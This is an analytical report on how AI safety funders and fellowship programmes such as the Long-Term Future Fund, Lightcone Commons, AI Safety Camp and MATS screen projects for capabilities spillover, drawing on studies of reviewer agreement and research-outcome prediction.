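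This is a criterion for the people reviewing applications, and the ARM Fund doesn't say there that applicants must answer a question about it. The fund tries to screen out projects with a "sufficiently high probability of large downside risks", but gives no figure for the probability or the size, so reviewers must judge both. They might approve a method that would certainly save every AI developer 1% of its training costs because the effect is small, or a project with a one-in-fifty chance of a major breakthrough because the chance is small. If the fund supported dozens of projects like these, their combined effect could be considerable.

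The ARM Fund checks approved grants a second time before paying them. This second review covers matters outside the fund managers' main expertise, particularly charity law, and almost every grant passes. Technical spillover is supposed to be within the managers' expertise, so the process relies on them to catch it before they approve a grant.

Outsiders have had little chance to see how managers apply the rule. The ARM Fund promised detailed announcements of its own grants on its *Grants* page, but in the meantime the page listed projects the team had recommended at the Long-Term Future Fund.

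### What changed in 2026

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it because they had other work they thought was more valuable, and because many more funders now supported AI safety. Another reason, according to the outgoing head, was that some of the grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics, posed legal or reputational risks to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. Over time, he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit the Centre's operations. Legal risk shaped decisions even before anyone applied because the Centre would bear the consequences, but nobody in the process had a similar stake in preventing spillover.

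About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applications and longtermist projects, which aim to improve the long-term future. About $0.9 million was to help start the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin. The new fund kept the open call for applications, rolling decisions and small grants to individuals. It took a new name because the outgoing head thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

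If he was right, the old fund's handling of spillover also depended on those people. The outgoing head planned to advise the new fund, and some former managers continued to make grants through the ARM Fund or Lightcone Commons, a funding platform Habryka had recently started. The closure announcement explains what each organisation would fund and how the money would reach it, but gives no rule on spillover for the Transformative AI Fund or Lightcone Commons.

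Lightcone Commons was to handle most of the $2.8 million. It expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round, from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the ARM Fund, and to hold further rounds about every three months. It also imported almost all of the old fund's applications whose authors had agreed to share them. Several evaluators and funders could now consider a small project at once, where previously a few part-time managers would have reviewed it.

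### How the S-process handles an objection

Lightcone Commons uses the S-process, a method in which evaluators rank projects and funders choose how far to follow each evaluator. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and another programme, Lightspeed Grants, had already used it to distribute more than $100 million. As the Long-Term Future Fund describes it, the process has three parts:

1. Each evaluator puts the projects in order of priority.
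2. Each funder decides which evaluators to follow, and in what proportion.
3. If several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

Suppose two funders take part, one with $200,000 and the other with $100,000. The larger funder equally follows two evaluators, Ana and Ben. The smaller funder follows only Chloe. All three evaluators put the same $90,000 project first, so both funders want to support it. The larger funder has twice as much to give, so it pays $60,000 and the smaller funder pays $30,000.

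Now suppose Chloe decides that the project would speed up AI and leaves it off her list. Ana and Ben still put it first.

| | Chloe supports the project | Chloe thinks it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Larger funder pays | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Smaller funder pays | $30,000 | $0 |
| Project receives | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Chloe's objection changes who funds the project but not how much it receives. The smaller funder can spend its $30,000 on something else Chloe likes, while the larger funder has $30,000 less for the other projects on Ana's and Ben's lists.

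Her objection would carry more weight if the larger funder also trusted her, but how much more depends on how the process combines rankings. The simplest method would treat influence as a share of the budget. If the larger funder then gave Chloe half of its trust, Ana and Ben would still control $100,000, enough to pay for the whole project. Chloe would need more than 55% of the funder's trust before the project lost any funding. A method that averaged the rankings could push the project down the list sooner.

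The old fund's scoring would have produced a different result. If Ana and Ben each gave the project +4 and Chloe gave it −5, the average would be 1, well below any threshold the fund reported using. Averaging gives a determined objector nearly a veto. In the S-process example, Chloe can stop the larger funder from paying only by persuading it, or Ana and Ben, not to support the project.

The S-process is better if evaluators often exaggerate spillover, because it stops one anxious person from blocking good work. It is worse if harmful projects usually have a few sincere admirers, because it lets those projects find a sympathetic funder. The published description covers only priority orders, so it is unclear whether an evaluator can vote against a project or only rank it last.

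Personal relationships complicate screening further. A commenter on the closure announcement pointed out that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. Lightcone Commons had waived its fees on the old fund's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, but the waiver doesn't make it easier for an evaluator to call a friend's project dangerous.

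### Private rejections and public objections

A project rejected by one funder can still get money from another. Many of the proposals in Zhang's anonymised list later received funding elsewhere. Several donors told a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund that they had supported projects because they were confident the fund would also support them, but more slowly. When the manager checked, the fund had already rejected some of those projects.

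Zhang called this adverse selection. Other funders have already examined and rejected a growing share of the projects still looking for money, but a new funder may not know which ones or why. This can be worse than if each funder made independent mistakes, because a harmful project can get funded if only one funder misjudges it.

Sharing the reasons for every rejection would help, but Zhang explained why the fund usually kept them private. Some were based on confidential information. Publishing criticism takes time, can feel like an attack on someone with less power, and might scare off good applicants. Other funders might also follow a published verdict without checking it. These arguments seem strongest for doubts about a person's character. A capabilities objection usually concerns the research plan, so a funder could often share it without revealing anything private about the applicant.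 The funder would still have to avoid advertising a promising way to improve AI.

Manifund holds more of the discussion in public. Applicants publish their proposals and describe what could go wrong, and regrantors, donors and other readers can comment under their own names. Anyone who sees how a project could lead to spillover can say so on its page, where the applicant can respond and later funders can read the exchange.

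The format only helps if someone raises the problem. On its page seeking general support, MATS discussed four risks: choosing the wrong fellows, weak mentorship, too few jobs for alumni, and fellows who defer too much to their mentors. It answered each in some detail but did not include the risk that its training might advance capabilities. It listed alumni jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its successes.

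Several comments on the page came from people who admired or had worked with the programme. One donor, a MATS mentor, said his fellows had done excellent work. Another commenter praised a fellow's interpretability research for informing the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. That could be a clear gain for safety, but it also shows how quickly a fellow's results can reach a company that builds frontier models. People with direct experience of a project can give useful evidence about its quality, but they are also likely to favour it.

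Manifund may also be more willing to accept some bad grants. Replying to Zhang's post, a commenter from the platform doubted that it should spend much effort on adverse selection. They compared grants to early investments in start-ups, where missing one enormous success is worse than backing many failures. They imagined 100 projects, of which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 achieve nothing. Funding all of them would produce a net value of +600.

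Suppose careful screening would stop all four harmful projects but would also have a 50% chance of rejecting the great one. The expected result would fall to 500, so the funder would do better not to screen. The commenter also gave a less favourable example, with two projects worth +1,000 and three worth −1,000. Supporting all five would leave the world 1,000 worse off, while the same screening, with a 50% chance of rejecting each great project, would produce an expected gain of 1,000.

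The commenter's intuition was that the first example is closer to reality. Another participant objected that start-up investors don't face the same downside risk. Neither had data on how large or common the harms are. For spillover, a funder would also need to know whether the project that looks like the great success might also be the one that does the most damage.

### Holding money back

A funder can pay part of a grant upfront and the rest only if the project makes progress. The Long-Term Future Fund's report describes a 2021 grant in which the committee agreed to give Josh Jacobson $53,000 for research on productivity and personal safety, and a further $53,000 if his progress after six months was satisfactory. The committee split the payment because the request was fairly large and the project might not work, not because of capabilities, but the same arrangement would suit a technical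 project whose spillover can be measured only once there is a method to test.

A commenter on Zhang's post suggested that each funder could pay only its own share of a project. If enough funders had doubts, the project would receive less money, and none of them would have to reveal private information. This limits the damage from one enthusiastic funder unless another makes up the difference, as the larger funder did in the S-process example.

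Stanford University has tested a more formal way to hold back money, called the Ethics and Society Review. Researchers can't receive grants from participating programmes until they have completed a review of their project's risks to society. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports on its first year, when the university used it in a large AI grant programme.

Researchers first write a statement describing how the project could harm society, or particular groups within it, and how they will reduce those risks. A panel of academics from different disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes or raise a risk the researchers missed. The two sides can go back and forth until the panel is satisfied. Ordinary university ethics boards mostly protect people who take part in experiments, so they can approve a study without considering how others might use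 its results.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in that first year. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to involve a wide enough range of people, dual use (the potential for both harmful and beneficial uses) and unrepresentative data. When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed researchers who had been through the process, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to submit future projects.

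The survey was small, so the 58% figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 77%. It is also based on what researchers said about their plans, and Bernstein and colleagues did not test whether the changes prevented any harm. The survey suggests that researchers found the process tolerable, but those who depend on a grant programme may be reluctant to complain about its requirements.

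The Stanford panel did not screen specifically for capabilities spillover. Dual use is the closest of its common concerns, but a method can speed up AI development even when everyone who adopts it has good intentions. A small funder using this procedure would need to ask about spillover directly and have at least one reader who understood the research well enough to challenge the answer.

A small funder could reduce the workload by asking for a statement on capabilities spillover only after deciding that a project was otherwise worth funding. For the Long-Term Future Fund between May 2023 and March 2024, that would have meant reading 159 statements instead of 825, or about 14 a month. At an hour each, they would have taken roughly two working days a month. Many would have taken less, since a fund manager can quickly see that a biosecurity workshop or a translation project won't help anyone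 build a more capable AI model.

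## How do fellowships and research camps screen projects?

AI Safety Camp asks everyone who applies to lead a project to fill in a section on risks and downsides, and the organisers say they will refuse a project they expect to advance capabilities more than safety. MATS seems to have published no equivalent rule. It chooses mentors, who then choose fellows, and most projects take shape only after the fellows arrive. The camp therefore does most of its screening before the work begins, while MATS has more chances to notice a problem during it.

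### How AI Safety Camp judges a proposal

For its 2025 round, AI Safety Camp listed four things that the organisers would consider in a proposal:

- the theory of change
- whether the plan suits a remote team working for three months
- the downside risk
- whether the applicant has the skills, commitment and time to lead the project

AI Safety Camp's organisers describe faster capabilities progress as the most common downside risk of AI safety projects. They say they won't accept a project if they think it will "enhance capabilities more than safety", wording that appears in their calls for both the 2024 and 2026 rounds.

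AI Safety Camp's proposal template has a section where applicants must consider whether their project could be bad for the world overall. The organisers give progress in AI capabilities and "infohazards" (information that could cause harm if it spreads) as examples of how this could happen. They explain that ordinary failures, such as missing a deadline, don't belong in this section, and that some projects have no notable downside risk.

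That is probably true, but it lets applicants who haven't thought of a route from their research to better AI products honestly write that there is none. Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet makes this harder, at least in principle, because researchers must name at least one possible harm.

The proposal also has two conflicting purposes. Organisers use it to decide whether to accept the project, but they tell applicants to write it for potential team members, and they post the final version publicly. Describing a serious capabilities risk may put off the people an applicant hopes to recruit, but a vague description would be less useful for screening.

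The organisers can deal with some of this before they decide. Everyone who applies on time gets at least one call with a member of the team, followed by comments on the draft. Former project leads and a few other trusted people may comment too. The organisers judge only the revised proposal, which applicants had four weeks to prepare in the 2025 round and three in the 2026 round.

Suppose an applicant wants to make a chatbot better at planning so they can study whether it makes deceptive plans. An organiser might suggest studying an existing chatbot's plans instead, so the team could still investigate deception without building a better planner. A fund manager who only scores finished applications would have to accept or reject the original version.

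The organiser whose ideas best match the applicant's takes the lead in improving the project. That person is likely to understand the proposal well, but may also be the most inclined to like it. According to one organiser, each team member has been able to accept projects independently, so a sceptical colleague would not necessarily block a project.

An organiser's wider views about AI could also change the result. The 2024 round had a separate area for projects to restrict AI companies from building larger systems, based on the argument that nobody could learn to control such systems in time. Someone who accepts that argument will expect little safety benefit from most technical research, so even a small capability gain could outweigh that benefit. A more optimistic colleague could accept the same proposal under the same rule. The rule requires organisers to compare safety and capabilities,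 but they don't publish a method for doing so. They also don't say in their calls how many proposals they have refused on these grounds.

### An accepted project with an admitted risk

*Agency overhang as a proxy for sharp left turn*, a project in the 2025 round, shows how the rule can work in practice. It proposed to study abilities that AI models might already have but that nobody has yet drawn out, which researchers call an "overhang". Developers can draw some of it out with scaffolding, software built around a model to help it use tools or work through a long task.

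A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. According to the proposal, better scaffolding might lead to one by enabling new kinds of dangerous behaviour faster than researchers could find and remove them, even if the underlying model stayed the same. In the proposal, this was only one of several ways a sharp left turn might happen.

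If a company tests a model with poor scaffolding, it may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless, and users may discover the danger a few months later. Researchers who want to measure a model's untapped abilities may therefore need to find better ways of using it. If they succeed, they will have evidence of a danger, but also a method that other people could use to build more capable AI agents.

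The proposal acknowledged that the work could advance capabilities and included a plan for a private report. The camp accepted it, so an applicant can admit to a capabilities risk without being disqualified. This fits the wording of the rule, which allows some spillover if the organisers expect a larger safety benefit. How the organisers compared the two here is less clear. AI Safety Camp announced the round's projects with short summaries meant to attract team members, which are unlikely to explain why a project was accepted.

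AI Safety Camp (2025) later published the round's outputs, which included papers, community resources and grants for further research. It is unclear whether the overhang team wrote its private report or, if it did, who read it. Outsiders would find this hard to check for any private report, since such reports are meant to leave few public traces. Keeping the report private could also protect only the results, because the proposal was public and anyone could read the idea and try it.

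The organisers have much less control once a project starts. They told applicants for the 2024 round that projects would be entirely in the leads' hands and that the organisers were "just there at the start". If a plan failed, the lead would choose the new direction. Leads were also responsible for guiding the work in the 2025 and 2026 rounds. If a team finds a cheaper way to train models in its second month, the published process doesn't require anyone outside the team to review the project again.

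### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS begins with the mentor. Rocket and colleagues explain that the programme's leaders choose mentors first and then select fellows to suit them, because they think mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their research. For the winter 2023-24 cohort, the leaders mainly considered six questions about each potential mentor:

1. How much would supporting this research agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI, given what others are already doing?
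2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much could the field learn from exploring the agenda, and could it lead to a fundamentally new approach?
4. How much experience does the person have in research and mentoring?
5. How would they spend their time without MATS?
6. How would supporting them and their fellows affect the ideas and talent in the wider field?

None of these questions mentions capabilities. A reviewer could consider spillover under the first, since an agenda that speeds up dangerous AI does less to reduce risk overall, and could also raise it under the last. But a reviewer could answer all six in good faith without thinking about spillover.

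The question about experts was a recent addition. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) had listed the other five. After the winter cohort, MATS planned to set up an advisory board of senior people in AI safety to inform the choice of mentors and make the programme accountable to more people. For winter 2024-25, MATS assembled a team of expert advisers to select from 78 mentor applicants.

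MATS has also said that it looks for mentors with a record of high-quality research or strong endorsements from alignment researchers. These are sensible ways to avoid weak research, but they are little help in judging spillover. A researcher might earn a strong endorsement for a technique that turns out to be useful to every AI company.

MATS can influence many projects at once through its choice of mentors. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the exact computations inside a model, featured in 37% of the talks that fellows gave at the end of the winter 2023-24 programme. MATS decided that this was too much and planned to shift places towards other areas, including evaluations and methods for controlling AI systems. Its stated reason was the balance of the programme, not capabilities. But it could also reduce the places for an agenda whose spillover worried it, without judging each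 fellow's project separately.

### Research taste

MATS does hope fellows will learn to weigh capabilities risks. It aims to select and develop people with depth, breadth and "taste", by which it means good judgment about research direction. In the winter 2023-24 retrospective, its definition of taste included knowing "how to balance risks such as capabilities advancements". The definition it published after the previous summer's programme covered choosing first steps, questioning assumptions and knowing when to stop, but not capabilities.

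This gives fellows some responsibility for noticing spillover in their own work. A fellow who learns to do this may keep doing it for years after the programme, when no mentor or research manager is checking. That could matter more than one decision about a three-month project.

However, MATS did not measure this part of taste directly. Rocket and colleagues asked fellows to rate their research taste out of ten, meaning their ability to develop a research direction independently, for example by designing proposals, noticing confusion and abandoning unproductive ideas. Fellows' ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points during the programme. A fellow could have become much better at all these things without improving at recognising when a result would help build more powerful AI.

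### What the 2026 selection process measured

Until recently, each MATS research group reviewed its own applicants. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS moved part of the process to a central review, which it describes in an analysis of its selection methods (MATS, 2026). About 2,200 people applied, and about 120 received offers.

| Stage | What applicants provided | Who or what assessed it |
|---|---|---|
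| 1 | Background, motivation and preferred research areas | A language model removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard |
| 2 | Evidence of their skills | A language model scored it against written criteria, and about 600 people advanced |
| 3 | Applications to particular research groups | Mentors reviewed and ranked the applicants |

In the empirical track, which is for people who run experiments, MATS combined the second-stage scores in a formula:

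Overall score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS based half of the technical score on machine learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. It also reduced the research score for applicants whose experience was less relevant to the groups they wanted to join, multiplying it by 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 for more distant experience.

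For example, someone who scored 80 for research, 80 for technical skills and 60 for soft skills would get 77 overall if their experience was directly relevant, and 61 if it was distant. An AI company hiring for a capabilities team would value most of the same skills. The formula measures whether people can do research, but not what that research might lead to.

The two governance tracks used different criteria. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, their second stage combined research skills with analytical communication, and adjusted the research score for relevance to both policy and technical work. These criteria also measure the applicant, and there was no separate score for a project's side effects.

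MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a "theory of change" score, from 0 to 100, that was part of the application. Applicants ranked a set of AI risks, and the score measured how closely their ranking matched a reference order. MATS wanted to know whether people were working on AI safety for the right reasons. The name makes the score sound closer to project screening than it was, since an applicant could match the reference order exactly and then propose a method that made all AI systems more capable.

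The process for winter 2027 is similar. In the empirical track, MATS tests technical skill and research taste before applicants choose which groups to apply to. If the taste test reflects the 2024 definition, it might include a question about capabilities, but MATS doesn't say in its public description whether it does.

Mentors have the best opportunity to consider spillover, since they interview applicants and set practical tests. Some also ask for a research proposal, but the fellow may end up doing a different project. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows develop their research directions with mentors during the programme. The published descriptions of these stages don't require anyone to assess a project's effect on capabilities, although a mentor may do so anyway.

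### What research managers see each week

Research managers get involved once there is a project to discuss. MATS first tried the role in autumn 2023, with fellows supervised by Ethan Perez. A member of staff met each of them every week and asked four things:

- how the project was going
- what was holding it up
- whether they needed more computing
- whether they had any feedback for Perez

The research manager then summarised the answers in a weekly report. Perez said these notes provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. MATS introduced the role more widely that winter, and 92% of the 56 fellows who completed the final survey had met a research manager at least once.

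The four questions don't cover spillover, but the answers might reveal it. Suppose a fellow is building a detector for dishonest answers and says in week five that the same method also makes the model cheaper to run. A research manager could suggest that the fellow speak to the mentor before telling anyone else. But a manager who saw the finding only as good news would probably record it as progress.

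The outcome depends partly on what the manager knows. In the winter 2023-24 survey, 40% of mentors who had worked with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. MATS said research experience would be a key factor in its next round of hiring. MATS could also make the problem easier to spot by adding a fifth question, such as whether any recent result would help someone build a more capable model. Answering it would take a minute or two in most weeks.

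Fellows may still be reluctant to answer honestly. Mentors help decide who can stay for an extension, and Rocket, Gil and colleagues noted that this could discourage fellows from revealing problems. Before MATS introduced research managers, it offered a coaching service that kept its conversations separate from the people who evaluated fellows, but research managers are supposed to keep mentors informed. This is useful when a fellow has missed something the mentor would recognise, but awkward if the fellow thinks the mentor's whole agenda helps capabilities.

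MATS also employed a community manager, who handled conflicts and offered emotional support. One fellow in the winter 2023-24 cohort credited this person with "directing me to people I could talk to about dual use concerns". The retrospective doesn't describe the research or what happened next.

### What goes into a research plan

MATS's closest equivalent to AI Safety Camp's template is its research plan. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for the summer 2024 cohort, calls for two to five pages and suggests that fellows spend five to eight hours writing the plan. Each plan should cover the threat, the theory of change, the planned activities, the main ways the project might fail, the reason for choosing it and possible further work after the programme.

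MATS modelled the plan on its idea of a perfect application to the Long-Term Future Fund. It wanted fellows to examine their projects critically and to learn to explain the importance of their research persuasively to funders. Those aims can conflict when the research has a serious downside, since applicants trying to be persuasive may write as little as possible about that downside.

Graders award up to 20 points for the threat, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned activities. The word "capabilities" does not appear in the instructions or the grading criteria. The closest item is in the theory of change section, where graders check whether the fellow has identified any dual-use research or infohazard concerns and has a plan to deal with them.

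A careful fellow would probably include capabilities spillover here, but another might think only of criminals or terrorists and conclude that a method for making models more efficient raises no concerns. MATS does give fellows a hint, because its reading list includes Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide, which contains the X-Risk Sheet.

Few of the points in MATS's grading depend on spillover. MATS doesn't say how it divides the 40 points for the theory of change among its three headings. One of these, risk analysis, covers both how the project might fail and whether it is dual-use or involves infohazards. If graders weight the headings and topics equally, the dual-use and infohazard topic is worth 40 ÷ 3 ÷ 2, or about 6.7 points out of 100, so a fellow could ignore spillover and still get an excellent grade.

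One MATS employee and seven alumni graded the plans for the summer 2023 cohort. Ten alumni graded the following winter's plans, which received a median grade of 76, with a median of 32 out of 40 for the theory of change. Rocket and colleagues don't give separate figures for risk analysis, so it's unclear whether fellows usually discussed harmful uses or lost points for leaving them out.

Even a perfect grader could do little to change a project, because fellows submit the plan about halfway through the programme and in 2024 MATS promised feedback only by the end of the programme. By then, a fellow might already have run the experiments and told colleagues the results. The mentor's assessment also counted for more than the plan in decisions about extensions. MATS therefore used the plan mainly to make fellows think about their projects, and it may work better for that than for stopping a project.

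The criteria may have improved since 2024. By its ninth cohort, MATS had introduced a new grading scheme with a wider scope. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* suggests that the scheme may partly measure how much a project reduces AI risk, as distinct from how well the fellow carries it out. A grader judging risk reduction would have more reason to consider spillover, but the analysis does not explain how graders should weigh it.

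Fellows also present their work in a talk at the end of the programme. MATS's *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023) told graders to give the highest mark for explaining the purpose of the research only to fellows who addressed "failure modes, hazards, and other risks with care". An audience member who notices a capabilities risk at this stage can still influence what the fellow publishes or does next. But the audience may include funders, potential employers and other fellows, so the talk may also be the first time a large group hears a result that the fellow should have kept private.

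### An outside check that disappeared

Some MATS fellows used to face another review if they wanted to continue their projects after the main programme. In 2023-24, MATS considered whether they had won independent funding, because a funder's decision provided an outside evaluation of their research. Of the 42 fellows in the winter cohort who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their projects, 30 succeeded. A fund manager worried about capabilities could therefore object before a project received several more months of support.

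According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the programme now arranges funding for extensions itself. Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts have been accepted. This arrangement spares fellows from writing a grant application while finishing their research, and from leaving because a fund has run out of money. It also lets a project continue for another six to twelve months without an outside funder reading about it.

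The old arrangement was not a strict test for spillover, because the fund's managers had little time, but they had no stake in the mentor's research agenda. MATS could keep some of that independence by asking one outside researcher to read the plan of any fellow whose extension might raise a capabilities concern.

### Changing a project instead of refusing it

When a mentor discovers a spillover risk halfway through a fellowship, the fellow has already moved to Berkeley or London and may have spent weeks on the project. It is too late to reject the application, but there are usually several ways to reduce the risk without ending the work.

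The simplest option is to ask a narrower question. AI Safety Camp encourages applicants with very ambitious projects to choose a smaller goal, and its template has them describe the most and least ambitious versions. The organisers do this mainly so that projects fit into three months, but it could also reduce spillover. For example, a team studying AI agents could compare scaffolding that is already public instead of inventing something better.

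Narrowing a project can also remove the reason for doing it. The interesting part of the project on agency overhang was the ability that models have but don't yet show. Tests with existing scaffolding would show what models can do today, but might reveal little about that unused ability. Whoever suggests narrowing a project therefore has to check that the smaller version would still tell people something useful about safety.

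Another option is to keep the research the same but change its output. Applicants to the camp must say what they will produce by the end, such as a blog post, a paper, a website or code. Code is the easiest of these for an engineer to reuse. A team that found a way to elicit dangerous capabilities from a model could publish how often the method worked without releasing the software or the exact instructions.

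Leaving the best part out of a paper would make the result harder for other people to check and give the team less to show future employers. More than 60% of fellows in the winter 2023-24 cohort said at the end of the programme that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety. A mentor with a permanent job has less to lose by leaving material out. If a programme wants fellows to do the same, it could offer a detailed private reference or count the unpublished work when deciding who gets an extension.

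Both programmes let people limit who sees their work. The camp recommends that applicants allow anyone with the link to comment on a draft, but lets them restrict access to three organisers. MATS tells fellows to contact a member of staff about using another format if they or their mentor think a research plan would contain infohazards. It made a similar offer for the 2023 talks.

These options work best if someone recognises the danger early. An applicant to the camp can keep a draft private, but must agree to a public plan before recruiting the team. That plan could describe the general question and leave out a promising technique, although potential team members would then know less about the project. At MATS, a fellow who has already discussed the technique in a group meeting or shared a draft on the programme's messaging system can't easily make it secret again.

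The project's lead would also need to choose who receives a private report, based on the particular risk, and agree with those readers on whether they could pass it on. Sending it to the safety team at an AI company might help the company fix the problem, but that team's colleagues may build the next model and could use the method in it. An independent evaluator might have less reason to use the method to improve a product, but also less power to make a company respond.

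Delaying publication is another option, though neither the camp's template nor the MATS instructions specify a waiting period. Suppose a fellow finds a training shortcut while studying how models learn to deceive. The fellow could tell a few safety researchers immediately and wait six months before publishing the details. If companies were likely to find the shortcut within a month, the delay would mostly slow down other safety researchers. It would be more useful if nobody else was close to finding the shortcut and the researchers who had been told could use the time to build a defence.

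Someone has to be responsible for the decision when the six months are over, which is difficult for a camp team whose members may stop working together after three. A MATS fellow on an extension is likely to have the same mentor for longer, so the two could set a date to look at the evidence again.

A fellow who disagrees with the mentor's research agenda itself may prefer to work for someone else. Several MATS fellows have changed mentors during the programme because their research interests diverged or because another mentor suited their needs better. None of the published reasons involve capabilities, but a fellow with that concern could use the same arrangement to leave a project without leaving MATS. Switching mentors would do less to prevent the spillover, since the original mentor could continue the project alone or offer it to another fellow.

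## How much does reviewer expertise help?

When a fellow and a mentor disagree about whether a project helps capabilities, the mentor usually knows more about the research but can still be wrong about spillover. To judge spillover, a reviewer may need to know whether the method will work, whether capabilities teams would use it, and whether the applicant will be careful with the results. A reviewer can be excellent at judging one of these and poor at judging the other two.

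A hypothetical proposal might aim to find the part of a model that tracks whether a statement is true, and use it to train the model to be more honest. An interpretability researcher might know that similar attempts have failed. An engineer who trains commercial models might have no opinion on those attempts, but know that their company would quickly adopt any cheap way to detect true statements. The applicant's former supervisor might know neither, but remember that the applicant once posted a surprising result online before showing it to anyone.

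A reviewer can judge one question accurately and still get the overall risk of spillover wrong by misjudging another. Suppose a proposed method has a 20% chance of working and, if it works, a 50% chance that companies adopt it. The chance of spillover is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%. A reviewer who gets the first figure right but puts the second at 5% will estimate 1%, a tenth of the true figure.

### Predicting whether a method will work

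Technical reviewers should have their biggest advantage in predicting which methods will work, but that advantage may be small. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked experts which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. About two-thirds had published on their topic. On 45 pairs, the five experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance.

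The experts didn't agree with each other much either. Each sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins.

The pairs were difficult, and the experts spent only nine minutes on each. With 45 pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. But even when Wen and colleagues used the same 45 pairs to pick the best expert on each topic, accuracy rose only to 60%.

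One reason may be that reviewers take too much on trust. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out ideas that experts had already judged on paper, and other reviewers then judged the results. The study found that the first reviewers had often assumed the method would be effective and overlooked weaknesses that the experiments later exposed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that ideas from a language model lost their lead in effectiveness once someone had tried them, falling from 6.00 to 4.13, while human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78.

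A reviewer who assumes that a method will work will overestimate both its safety benefit and its spillover. An enthusiastic fund manager may then notice only the benefit, while a worried one may notice only the spillover.

Language models may now be better at this than people. A model that Wen and colleagues (2025) trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons scored 64.4% on the same 45 pairs, although that was only seven more correct answers than the experts gave. Models without the extra training did no better than chance. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested much newer models on eight AI research tasks. The model or human expert designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the designer used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than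 half the computing time to reach the same score.

Those models could learn from each result before trying again, which a grant reviewer can't do. In a test closer to grant review, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. The models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the score wouldn't change and the best accuracy that random variation would allow.

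A small fund could use such a model to get a cheap second opinion on whether a method will work. It could also use it to predict whether the method is likely to raise scores on general capability tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika want that measurement, but no applicant can supply it in advance. The model might not predict whether a company would adopt the method. Wen and colleagues could train their model because thousands of papers report which method performed better, but there seems to be no comparable record of safety projects and the spillover they caused. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every model a fixed problem, so they didn't test whether the models could tell which problems are worth solving.

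### How often experts agree

Two large experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, show how much a decision can depend on who makes it. In 2014, the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and found different decisions on 203, or 23.0% (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). If the committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have differed on about 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

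*The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of reviews at another machine learning conference, checked its estimates of review noise against both experiments. Its model closely matched the 2021 result when it simulated three reviewers per paper.

When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the 2021 committees each other's reviews, about half of those who replied said the paper had been borderline, and only 7% said the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. A second reader may be more useful for finding such problems than for refining an average score.

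Grant reviewers are no more consistent. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They calculated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers or chance. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging several independent reviews raises it according to a standard formula:

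Reliability of the average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one review has a reliability of 0.23, using two reviewers raises the reliability to 0.37 and using three raises it to 0.47. A fund would need 11 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund had one evaluator and a second look from the chair.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists' scores differed by about 15% more than those of general panel members, contrary to their expectation that specialists would agree more. Scores from reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth differed by about 6% less. Neither effect is large, and the funders didn't assign reviewers at random, so specialists may have received the harder applications. Specialists may also have noticed real problems that a generalist would miss, and disagreed about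 how serious those problems were.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, a 2016 study of research funding, found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed about as often as pairs with less on whether an application deserved funding. Both kinds of pair agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones.

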